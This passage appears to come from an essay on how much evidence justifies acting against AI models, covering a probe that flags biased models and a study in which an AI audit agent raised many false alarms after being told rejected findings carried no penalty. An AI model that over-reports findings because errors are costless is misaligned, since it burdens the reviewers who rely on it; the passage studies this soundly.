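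The larger the estimated harm, the weaker the evidence needed to justify acting. If a biased model would cost £10 billion, the company could justify withdrawing models flagged by a probe with a false-positive rate of about 27 percent. This makes it tempting to exaggerate the harm. Inquisitors believed that heresy endangered souls, and someone who values a soul highly enough can justify acting on evidence as weak as a clean shirt worn on a Saturday. In fact secret Judaism did no harm, so the true value of *m* was zero, *p* would have had to be greater than 1, and no evidence could have justified a trial. A developer who cites a very large harm therefore needs evidence of that harm as well as of the disposition.

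The cost of a false alarm can be just as hard to settle. In a simulated audit of Brazilian accounts, *Priced, not passed* (2026) found that adding an AI agent caught 9 more real problems and raised 123 more false alarms. On average, the agent was worth having only if a false alarm cost less than about 581 reais. The researchers had chosen two prices in advance, 250 and 1,500 reais, and the agent was worth having at the first but not the second. They had also told the agent that a rejected finding carried no penalty, which may be why it raised so many false alarms.
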